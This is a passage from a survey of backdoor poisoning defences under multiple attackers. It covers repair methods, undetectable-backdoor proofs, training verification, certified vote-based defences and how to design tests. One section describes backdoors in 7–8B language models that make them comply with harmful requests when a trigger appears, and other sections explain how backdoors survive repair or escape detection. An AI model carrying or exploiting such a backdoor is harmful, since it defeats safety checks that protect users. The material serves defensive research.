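Fine-tuning continues training the model on clean examples. Because none of these contains the trigger, they don't directly train the model to ignore it, and the backdoor may or may not fade as the parameters change.

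Fine-pruning first removes the neurons that clean examples barely activate, on the theory that the backdoor depends on those neurons, and then fine-tunes the model. If a backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, pruning can't remove it without making the model worse at that task. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly reduced their traffic-sign model's accuracy.

In neural attention distillation (NAD), the buyer trains the suspect model to match the attention maps of a second network, called the teacher. These maps show where in an image each layer responds most strongly. The teacher is normally a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model, so a backdoor that survives fine-tuning may also be in the teacher.

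Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) slightly perturbs a model's neurons in the way that most increases its errors on clean examples. Neurons that belong to a backdoor tend to be unusually sensitive to this, because a small change in them can make the model predict the target label. ANP removes the most sensitive neurons, so if two backdoors differ in sensitivity, it may remove one and keep the other.

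### Ten triggers in one classifier

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten triggers in the same image classifier and tested whether detection and repair still worked. The triggers included a single pixel, the BadNets checkerboard, a slightly altered version of it, stripes, a photo filter, a warp and a pattern computed separately for each image. They trained two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

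In parallel poisoning, each trigger has its own set of images, and the model learns all the triggers in one training run. Li and colleagues relabelled the poisoned images in three ways: with the same target for all the triggers, with the next class in the list for each image, or with random targets. The table shows the average ASR across the ten triggers and four networks.

| Total share poisoned (per trigger) | Same target | Next class | Random targets |
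|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1%) | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 1% (0.1%) | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.5% (0.05%) | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.2% (0.02%) | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

At the highest rate, the backdoors barely interfered with one another. On ResNet-18, the ten triggers averaged 97.95% together and 97.96% when each was used alone. Each trigger used alone apparently had the full 10% of poisoned data, so having a tenth as many poisoned images made almost no difference. By contrast, in the shared pool of Datta and colleagues, five attackers mostly failed even though each poisoned 2.4% of the data.

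At the lowest rate, each trigger had only ten of the 50,000 training images. When all the triggers had the same target, the pattern computed for each image still reached 90%, while three other triggers stayed below 6%. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to weak triggers, not interference. They may be right, but they report no single-trigger runs at these low rates, so it is hard to tell which explanation is correct.

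The checkerboard trigger and its altered version, which look alike, provide better evidence of interference. Both reached almost 100% with a shared target and about 93% under the next-class rule. With random targets, they fell to 52% and 42%, while the other eight triggers stayed above 88%. This fits the earlier inference that similar triggers help one another only when they share a target.

The triggers coexisted less well on larger photographs. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, with five triggers, a shared target and 10% poisoning, four triggers averaged attack success rates of at least 85%, but the fifth reached only 31%.

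### Triggers added in sequence or blended together

In sequential poisoning, Li and colleagues trained the same model on one trigger after another, for ten epochs each. Later triggers usually overwrote earlier ones. The attack success rate of the single-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after the model learned the checkerboard, and to 2.5% after the next trigger.

An overwritten backdoor can come back, however. The checkerboard trigger's ASR fell to 45% as other triggers were added, then returned to 100% when the model learned the trigger computed for each image. Li and colleagues suggest that the two triggers have similar pixels. A buyer should test a repaired model again after any further training, because another attacker's poisoned data might revive a backdoor that seemed gone.

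In hybrid poisoning, attackers collude by blending several triggers into the same images. A blend of four triggers reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%. By the end of training, the photo filter alone still had an ASR of 53% and the warp alone had 21%, so removing the backdoor for the full blend might leave some of the individual triggers working.

The order in which the triggers were blended affected how well each one worked alone. Each new trigger made up 25% of the resulting image and reduced everything already there to 75% of its strength. The first of four triggers therefore ended up at about 11% strength, which may be why later ones sometimes masked it.

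### Testing detection and repair on ten triggers

Li and colleagues tested detection and repair only on the models with parallel poisoning. Neural Cleanse and three other detectors did well when all ten triggers had the same target. The study measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. AUROC fell by nearly 50% under the next-class rule and by nearly 40% with random targets. No detector could identify the attacked classes in either case.

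This agrees with the ten-class example. If all the triggers share a target, nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes stay clean. If ten triggers each have a random target, they cover 6.5 classes on average, more than half. The next-class rule causes a further problem because Neural Cleanse searches for triggers that send every image to one class, which next-class triggers don't do.

Li and colleagues used 500 clean images for the repairs. Besides the four methods described above, they tried the Anti-Backdoor Model (ABM), which is meant to counter a backdoor without altering the suspect model. The table gives the average remaining ASR, with the lowest and highest values across the ten triggers in brackets. The averages are recalculated from the individual results because some of the published averages are wrong by up to about two points.

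| Repair | Clean accuracy, same target | Same target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 98.2% (93–100) | 82.4% (77–90) | 87.8% (39–100) |
| Fine-tuning | 91.4% | 78.7% (19–99) | 68.2% (25–81) | 86.3% (32–100) |
| Fine-pruning | 83.0% | 65.1% (23–97) | 64.3% (42–83) | 80.1% (39–99) |
| NAD | 85.5% | 30.8% (11–68) | 53.5% (20–84) | 62.9% (34–99) |
| ANP | 85.3% | 9.7% (0–43) | 67.5% (22–91) | 79.1% (3–100) |
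| ABM | 89.5% | 25.7% (15–34) | 48.7% (40–58) | 66.2% (41–88) |

The ranges matter more than the averages because a repair can work on one backdoor and fail on another. With random targets, ANP reduced the ASR of the warp to 3% but left the ASR of the pattern computed for each image at 100%. A buyer who tested only the warp would have concluded that the repair had worked. ANP also raised the ASR of the altered checkerboard from 39% to 84%, so repairing one backdoor can strengthen another.

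In Li and colleagues' experiments, ANP reduced the single-pixel trigger's ASR to 0% when all ten triggers had the same target. This contradicts their conclusion that no method completely removes any of the triggers. The model was still unsafe, because the stripe trigger kept an ASR of 43%.

It is less clear that having ten triggers caused these failures, because Li and colleagues don't report the same repairs on models with a single trigger. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning also failed in Lian and colleagues' experiments on split triggers, where every model had only one target. Comparing shared and random targets is more informative because both cases used ten triggers. ANP left an average ASR of about 10% with shared targets and 79% with random ones, so a repair that works against colluders who share a target may still fail against independent attackers.

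Li and colleagues report that combining methods worked better. In preliminary tests, they used unlearning to make the backdoor easier to find, then applied ANP or fine-tuning. This reduced the ASR to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%. They give no results for individual triggers or targets, so a buyer can't yet tell whether this solves the problem of uneven removal.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

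Even with one attacker, stopping the original trigger may not be enough. Two of Wang and colleagues' face-recognition models also responded to reconstructed triggers that the attacker had never used in training. These triggers were only 9% and 16% of the size of the originals and appeared in different places, but they worked on more than 97% of images.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for such alternative triggers after a repair. They first measured how the original trigger changes the features a network computes late in its calculation. If $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the average features of images with and without the trigger, the backdoor's direction is

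$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

They then altered each test image slightly so that the model would choose the target label and the features would move along $d$. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 after NAD and after BAN, a repair method that fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons.

| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
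|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern computed for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that these repairs remove the trigger but leave the backdoor in place. They also tried training the model to ignore the alternative triggers, but for three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, those triggers still had an ASR above 95%.

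These figures are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than they appear. Each alternative trigger is a small change computed for a single image, and such changes can also fool classifiers that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers had no effect on clean models, but they don't report searching for alternative triggers on those models. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor. A standard attack that aimed only for the target label, without using the backdoor's direction $d$, reached 97% to 100% on three of the four unrepaired CIFAR-10 models, depending on how large a change it could make. Following $d$ may therefore not have been essential.

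A single pattern that worked on many images would be stronger evidence, but Abad and colleagues leave this to future work. Wang and colleagues reconstructed face-recognition triggers of this kind, but did so before any repair.

The NAD results also relied on a clean teacher model trained on the unpoisoned dataset, which a buyer would not have. A buyer who did have one could use it instead of the backdoored model. Finally, Abad and colleagues worked with one backdoor at a time. If a model had several, each could have its own direction, and a buyer would need to know a trigger for each backdoor to measure its direction.

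### Planting a backdoor to remove others

Language models are harder to inspect in this way because they have no short list of classes to search. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) propose that the buyer plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, in the hope that the hidden one disappears too. They mainly studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

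1. The buyer takes 200 harmful requests, adds a chosen trigger such as "BadMagic", and trains the model to comply with them. Training on other harmful requests paired with refusals keeps the model from complying when there is no trigger.
2. The buyer then trains the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain the planted trigger.

The method depends on different triggers having similar effects inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that each trigger made to the neuron outputs in every layer. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was lower for a harmful answer obtained without a backdoor, even when its meaning closely matched that of a triggered answer, which suggests that similar answers alone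 don't explain the result.

The table shows the ASR in the buyer's setting, before the buyer planted anything and after the complete repair. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Hidden trigger | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% → 1.0% | 84.8% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% → 2.0% | 74.7% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0% |

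The repair took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective, leaving attack success rates of 24% to 88% on Llama. The second step, training the model to refuse requests containing a strange word, might be enough by itself, but nobody has tested it without the first. The repair lowered Mistral's helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale.

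An attack counts as successful here if the answer contains no recognised refusal phrase. Each result comes from one run on 99 test requests, so small differences mean little. The results for writing styles are especially hard to interpret. When Iwahana and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in the style of the Bible, models that had never learned this style as a trigger failed to refuse 72% to 86% of them. Some of the apparent success of the Shakespearean trigger may therefore come from the rewriting itself.

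Iwahana and colleagues also put three hidden backdoors in each model, one for each type of trigger in the table. Removing the planted backdoor reduced the success rates of all three to 4% or less. This is the most encouraging result so far for removing several backdoors together, but they added the hidden and planted backdoors in the same training run. A buyer can plant a backdoor only after the hidden ones are in place, and Iwahana and colleagues didn't test three hidden backdoors in that setting.

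All three hidden backdoors also had the same aim. When the planted backdoor instead made the model begin its answers with an insult, removing it had much less effect on the hidden backdoor for harmful requests. The hidden backdoor's ASR fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and it rose slightly on Mistral. The repair may therefore work against several attackers who all want the model to comply with harmful requests, but leave in place a rival's backdoor that inserts an insult or a false answer. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several backdoors with different aims, but they have not tested this, and the buyer would still have to guess what each attacker wanted.

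## Verifying the training run and proving limits on the damage

Every inspection method in the last section relies on traces that a backdoor leaves in the finished model. Some backdoors leave no trace that a practical test could find, so a customer who hires a trainer may need to check the training run itself. Even if the run is carried out correctly, the model can learn a backdoor from poisoned data. Some training methods therefore come with a certificate, which is a proof that poisoning below a stated limit cannot change a prediction. If there are several attackers, the limit applies to their combined poisoning.

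### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave two main constructions for backdoors. The first works with any classifier and adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would take an impractical amount of computing time. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, a buyer who inspects the model's internals might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it.

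The second construction survives an inspection of every parameter, but it applies only to a small network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ are drawn at random and then stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the fixed numbers from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to an input flips the sign of every term in the sum, which reverses the model's answer. The trainer does everything else honestly, including using the right data.

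A test for this backdoor would have to tell the two distributions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with access to the parameters, the training data and the random numbers. The proof doesn't cover networks that train all their layers, as most do, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive such training.

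Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a weakness in the second construction. Someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the hidden pattern, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage. They propose a backdoor for deeper networks that even unlimited computing power could not reliably detect, and prove that nobody can efficiently match its effect without the secret. But the first layer must again be random and fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. This backdoor also lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical, rather than produce a chosen label.

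*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the claim to pre-trained image classifiers, but it proves only that the backdoored model is hard to tell from a noisy copy of the original, not from the original itself. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its method far from practical. Real attackers probably don't need these constructions yet, since ordinary backdoors already get past many detectors, so the proofs matter more as a reason not to expect a perfect detector.

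### Defending without finding the backdoor

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result will almost always give the correct answer.

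Similar proofs exist for machine-learning models, but only where the correct labels follow a fairly simple rule, such as one close to a linear function or a polynomial. The labels for photographs of road signs probably don't follow such a rule. A more familiar approach is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input, but an attacker who expects this can corrupt all the nearby inputs too.

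Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. In their setting, the attacker changes the model's answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, including a trigger chosen at random. A defender with unlimited computing power can tell the trigger from an ordinary input with a probability of

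$$1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$$

or by guessing, if that is better. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different functions the type of model can represent, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If $k$ attackers each change a different share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the total is $k\varepsilon$, so the defender's chance of failure can grow $k$-fold whether or not the attackers coordinate. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed for all functions that reasonably small circuits can compute, which makes a general method for neural networks unlikely.

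### Replaying parts of the run

The simplest way to check a hired trainer is to repeat its work, but a customer who could do that would not need a trainer. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves the parameters every $k$ steps and records which data it used and how. The customer starts from a saved state $W_t$, trains for $k$ steps on the listed data, and accepts if the result $W'_{t+k}$ is close to the next saved state:

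$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because even honest runs vary slightly with hardware and software. To save time, the customer can check only the largest updates in each epoch, assuming that a forged record needs some large jumps.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first attack, which forges a record with less computation than honest training requires. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the method's designers, could not get one of the attack's two versions to work. The other required the attacker to choose the interval $k$, which should be up to the customer. Their own attacks needed less computation and worked across different settings. These attacks exploited the check's tolerance for error and the fact that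 it covers only the updates that look largest, which a forger can influence. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove this kind of check secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

These papers mostly concern a trainer who wants to skip the work of training. A trainer planting a backdoor may be willing to do that work and only needs to hide the poisoned steps. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) tries to make cheating unprofitable, but this won't deter an attacker who expects to profit from using the backdoor.

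Checks are more useful when the trainer can't predict them. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), the customer divides the run into shorter sub-runs and repeats a random selection on other companies' servers. It then looks for a provider whose updates differ from the others', so it doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like. If the customer repeats each sub-run with probability $q$ and the attacker tampers with $m$ of them, the chance of repeating at least one of those is

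$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

With $q$ at 10%, the chance of detection is 88% if the attacker tampers with 20 sub-runs, but only 10% if it tampers with one. A trainer who writes parameters in by hand may need only one sub-run, especially if it is the last, because no honest training follows. The customer should therefore always repeat the last sub-run.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every training step without saving all the parameters each time. The trainer's software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and stores a hash of the result along with hashes of the data. It also replays random steps during training. A verifier can later check the chain of hashes and confirm whether a particular example was in the training data. The fast version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter a disguised program that signs the records, even though the program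 runs on the trainer's own machines, where a determined attacker would have many chances to try.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the trainer prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure, while keeping the data and parameters private. The customer doesn't have to repeat any training steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for fine-tuning. Verification fails if the trainer uses unapproved data, skips or reorders updates, or changes the training settings.

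Proofs of training are difficult to use because they require so much computation. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early proofs covered only simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, aimed for networks with millions of parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite Kaizen, a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes less than a second per update for 10 million parameters, but they still consider such methods too slow for practical use.

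Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving much less. The trainer commits to the finished model, so it can't swap in another one later. An auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves what loss the model achieves on it. This is quick because the proof doesn't cover the training steps. But like a clean-accuracy check, it can miss a backdoor if the chosen text doesn't contain the trigger.

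### Having several providers do the same work

Refereed delegation avoids these proofs by hiring at least two providers for the same run and investigating only if they disagree. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this older idea to machine learning. The customer specifies the model, the initial parameters, the data and the settings. If the providers return identical models, the customer accepts the result. If two models differ, a referee, who may be the customer, traces the dispute to a single calculation. For a run of 8,000 steps, this could work as follows:

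1. Each provider sends hashes of 20 saved states, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differ.
2. The providers repeat the 400 steps before that point and send a hash for every 20 steps. They then repeat the first disputed group of 20 and send a hash for each step, which identifies the step where they first disagree.
3. Each provider sends hashes for all the operations in that step, such as matrix multiplications. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ and, if the providers agree on its inputs, recomputes it to see who is wrong.

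Each provider repeats 420 steps, about 5% of the run. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee's calculation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Honest providers must get exactly the same result for this to work. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that makes different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in the same order. RepOps slows training, and so far it works only with one GPU per provider and 32-bit numbers. Large language models usually train on many GPUs at lower precision, so the method isn't ready for them.

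The table gives costs from 2025 and 2026, apart from Kaizen's, which dates from 2024.

| Method | What it checks | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Recorded steps, with random replays | 2.02 billion parameters | At most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory |
| Kaizen (cited by Liang and colleagues) | Every training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
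| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model's loss on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds for the parts measured |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the parts measured |
| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | Agreement between providers on a training run | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 67% more time per provider on an A100 GPU, 374% more on a smaller T4 |
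| Verde | Agreement on a fine-tuning run | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 126% more time per provider on an A100 |

Training the smaller Llama model twice on A100s would take about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof requires at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original calculation.

### When every provider cheats

*Verde* reaches the right result if at least one provider is honest, however many others cheat. If all the providers cheat and collude, they can return the same backdoored model, so there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. If they cheat independently, they will probably return different models. The referee will then expose all but one of them and accept the backdoored model from the one that remains. Winning a dispute therefore doesn't prove that a provider is honest, and a customer who catches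 one cheat should consider hiring another provider to repeat the run.

Adding providers helps only if they are really separate. If each has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all are dishonest is 1% with two providers and 0.1% with three. These numbers mean little if all three rent machines in the same data centre, a risk that Arun and colleagues mention, or if one company owns them all.

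### A correct run on poisoned data

These methods protect only against a dishonest trainer, because they check whether the trainer did what the customer asked. If a supplier has already poisoned the customer's data, an honest trainer will train the supplier's backdoor into the model. Honest trainers will all return the same backdoored model, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run will be valid.

Random numbers are another weak point. In the second construction from 2022, the trainer runs the right algorithm on the right data but tampers with the random numbers, so a proof that covers only the algorithm and data would still pass. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, provided at least one is honest. A customer using *Verde* should generate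 the initial parameters itself instead of accepting a file from one of the providers.

### Certificates from a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage from poisoned data without trying to find it. The buyer uses a hash of each example to assign it to one of several partitions, trains a separate classifier on each partition, and has the classifiers vote on every prediction. Adding or removing one training example affects only one partition, so it can change at most one vote.

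Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 34 choosing "stop", ten choosing "speed limit" and six choosing other signs. The most a poisoned example can do is move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. The number of poisoned examples that the vote can tolerate is therefore

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{34 - 10}{2} \right\rfloor = 12$$

Twelve changed votes would leave the two classes tied at 22. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) breaks ties in favour of the class listed first. If "speed limit" is listed first, the vote tolerates only 11 changes. Altering an existing example amounts to removing one and adding another, and the new version may land in a different partition. One alteration can therefore change two votes, so a limit of 12 additions covers only six such alterations.

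If three attackers each add five examples, each is well below the limit of 12, but together they add 15. If they all want "speed limit", the vote could become 25 to 19 in their favour, even without any coordination between them.

If the attackers want three different answers, "stop" still wins, with at least 19 votes against at most 15 for "speed limit" and fewer for any other sign. But the buyer doesn't know what the attackers want, so the certificate has to count all the poisoned examples and cover the worst case, in which they work together. An attack that goes over the limit can therefore still fail, although the proof no longer rules out its success.

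The buyer can calculate the limit without a clean dataset by using the votes of classifiers trained on the suspect data, because if adding 12 examples can't change the answer, removing them can't either. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't also fool a model trained on clean data, as a sticker large enough to hide the word "stop" might.

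### How much poisoning the vote tolerates in practice

On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, the limit was only nine. The single-backdoor screening tests described earlier added 250 or 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, so the certificate would not have covered them. Three attackers with four images each would also exceed the limit.

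With more partitions, the same amount of poison can affect a smaller share of the votes, but each classifier has less data and the buyer has more classifiers to train. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer partitions by calculating how easily poisoning could change each classifier's vote, but only against attackers who alter labels. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient training method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

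The certificate also depends on an honest trainer. A dishonest one could put the same backdoor in all 50 classifiers, so a buyer who outsources the training also has to verify it.

### Certificates for federated learning

The same voting argument applies to federated learning if the operator divides the clients into fixed groups and trains a separate model with each group. Suppose 500 clients form 50 groups and the vote is again 34 to 10. Twelve malicious clients can change at most 12 votes, however much data they poison and however far they scale up their updates. The limit is now on the number of malicious clients instead of poisoned examples, so three attackers with five clients each would exceed it, as would one person with 13 fake accounts.

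This approach also works with secure aggregation, because the operator needs only each group's combined update. But each model learns from just ten clients, which may make it much less accurate, especially when client data is uneven.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single shared model instead. The server limits the size of the model's parameters and adds noise to them during training. To classify an image, it makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a vote among their predictions. It uses the result to calculate a radius for that image, and the prediction cannot change if the backdoor pattern in the training data is smaller than the radius.

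The calculation also depends on the number of attackers, the share of their data that they poison and the number of training rounds. A radius calculated for one attacker therefore may not hold for four, so the operator again has to decide how many to plan for. Fang and Chen tested CRFL against their own attack and found that adding enough noise to cover the trigger stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy.

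### Group privacy

Clipping and noise can also provide differential privacy, a guarantee that no single client has much influence on the finished model. Its original purpose was to protect clients' data, but it limits what a malicious client can do as well. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of client data that differ in one client. A pure guarantee of $\varepsilon$ means that, for any set $S$ of possible models,

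$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

To see what $k$ malicious clients can do, start with honest data $D_0$ and replace the honest clients one at a time until $k$ of them are malicious. Each replacement multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so after all $k$,

$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0) \in S]$$

A guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one client is therefore a guarantee of $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ clients, whether they belong to one person, to colluders or to strangers. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and honest training has a 1% chance of producing a model that reads a certain stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

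| Malicious clients | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Highest possible chance of the error | 1.6% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 54.6% | No limit |

With ten malicious clients, the formula gives 148%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

Gaussian noise, which servers commonly use, gives a weaker guarantee that adds a small allowance $\delta$ to the right-hand side. For $k$ clients, this allowance can grow to $k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta$. With the same $\varepsilon$ and a $\delta$ of 0.001%, it reaches 0.9% for ten clients. If the guarantee covers the whole training run, $k$ must include every malicious client that ever takes part, even if the server never samples two of them in the same round.

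## Designing and reading a test with several attackers

A certificate comes with a stated limit on the poisoning it covers. Most other defences are supported only by experiments, which cover only the attackers the researchers chose to include. Researchers testing a defence therefore need to choose the attackers carefully, and readers of a published claim need to work out which ones are missing.

### The test matrix

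Six choices define a test with several attackers.

| Choice | Options | What the options mean |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | If a bad round could contain more than eight, use that number instead. |
| Coordination | Colluding or independent | Colluders follow one plan. Independent attackers choose their triggers and tune their attacks without seeing one another's. |
| Targets | Same or different | The triggers all lead to one label, or each leads to its own. |
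| Budget | Fixed or additive | The attackers divide one attacker's budget, or each brings a full one. |
| Timing | Joint or sequential | The attackers are active over the same period, or they take turns. |
| Attack | Fixed or adaptive | The attackers ignore the defence, or they design their attack around it. |

With one attacker, only the last choice matters, which gives two cells. With two, four or eight attackers, the last five choices give 32 combinations for each number of attackers, so the full matrix has 98 cells. Running each cell six times would mean 588 runs for one defence, one dataset and one style of trigger. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) needed more than 170 days of computing for the 2,798 runs in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, or about an hour and a half per run. At that rate, the full matrix would take about 36 days, so most testers will have to leave cells out.

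The poisoning budget is easy to get wrong. Suppose a single attacker poisons 400 images. With an additive budget, four attackers poison 400 each, which shows what happens when more attackers are added. With a fixed budget, they poison 100 each, which helps to show whether the number of attackers matters in itself. The fixed-budget test also needs a control run in which one attacker poisons 100 images and nobody else attacks. The shared-pool experiments lacked this control.

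Lian and colleagues call two attacks update-matched if they have equal numbers of malicious updates and poisoned samples and equal total weight, and pixel-matched if they have equal numbers of updates and trigger pixels. An attack that splits a trigger over the same samples as a whole-trigger attack can't match it in both ways, because each sample carries only part of the trigger. A tester therefore has to choose one kind of matching and report which one was used.

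In federated learning, the tester can sample joint attackers at random or force them all into every round. Both are worth doing, because the forced rounds show the effect of a round in which random sampling selects every attacker.

### Which cells to run first

A sensible order starts with cheap tests that can rule a defence out.

1. **No attackers, with and without the defence.** This gives the defence's cost in clean accuracy. It also shows how often images with the trigger receive the target label when nobody has planted a backdoor.
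2. **One attacker with a fixed attack, with and without the defence.** If the attack fails without a defence, the test can't show that the defence works. The attack's code may be at fault, as Dao and colleagues found with several published attacks.
3. **One adaptive attacker.** Krum and clipping each failed against a single adaptive client, and a defence that fails here doesn't need a test with eight.
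4. **Four colluding attackers with the same trigger and target, an additive budget and joint timing.** Adding attackers of this kind raised the ASR in every undefended comparison that Lian and colleagues ran.
5. **Four independent attackers, first with different targets and then with the same one.** The clients, budget and timing should stay as in step 4. In the tests of Coward, FLAME missed far more independent attackers than colluders, and independent attackers with a shared target may strengthen one another.
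6. **Four adaptive attackers**, in whichever arrangement did the most damage in steps 4 and 5.

Tests with two and eight attackers can then show where the defence begins to fail, and fixed-budget tests can help explain why. Tests of sequential attacks can usually come later, since later backdoors tend to overwrite earlier ones. They matter more for a model that will go through further training, which can revive an overwritten backdoor.

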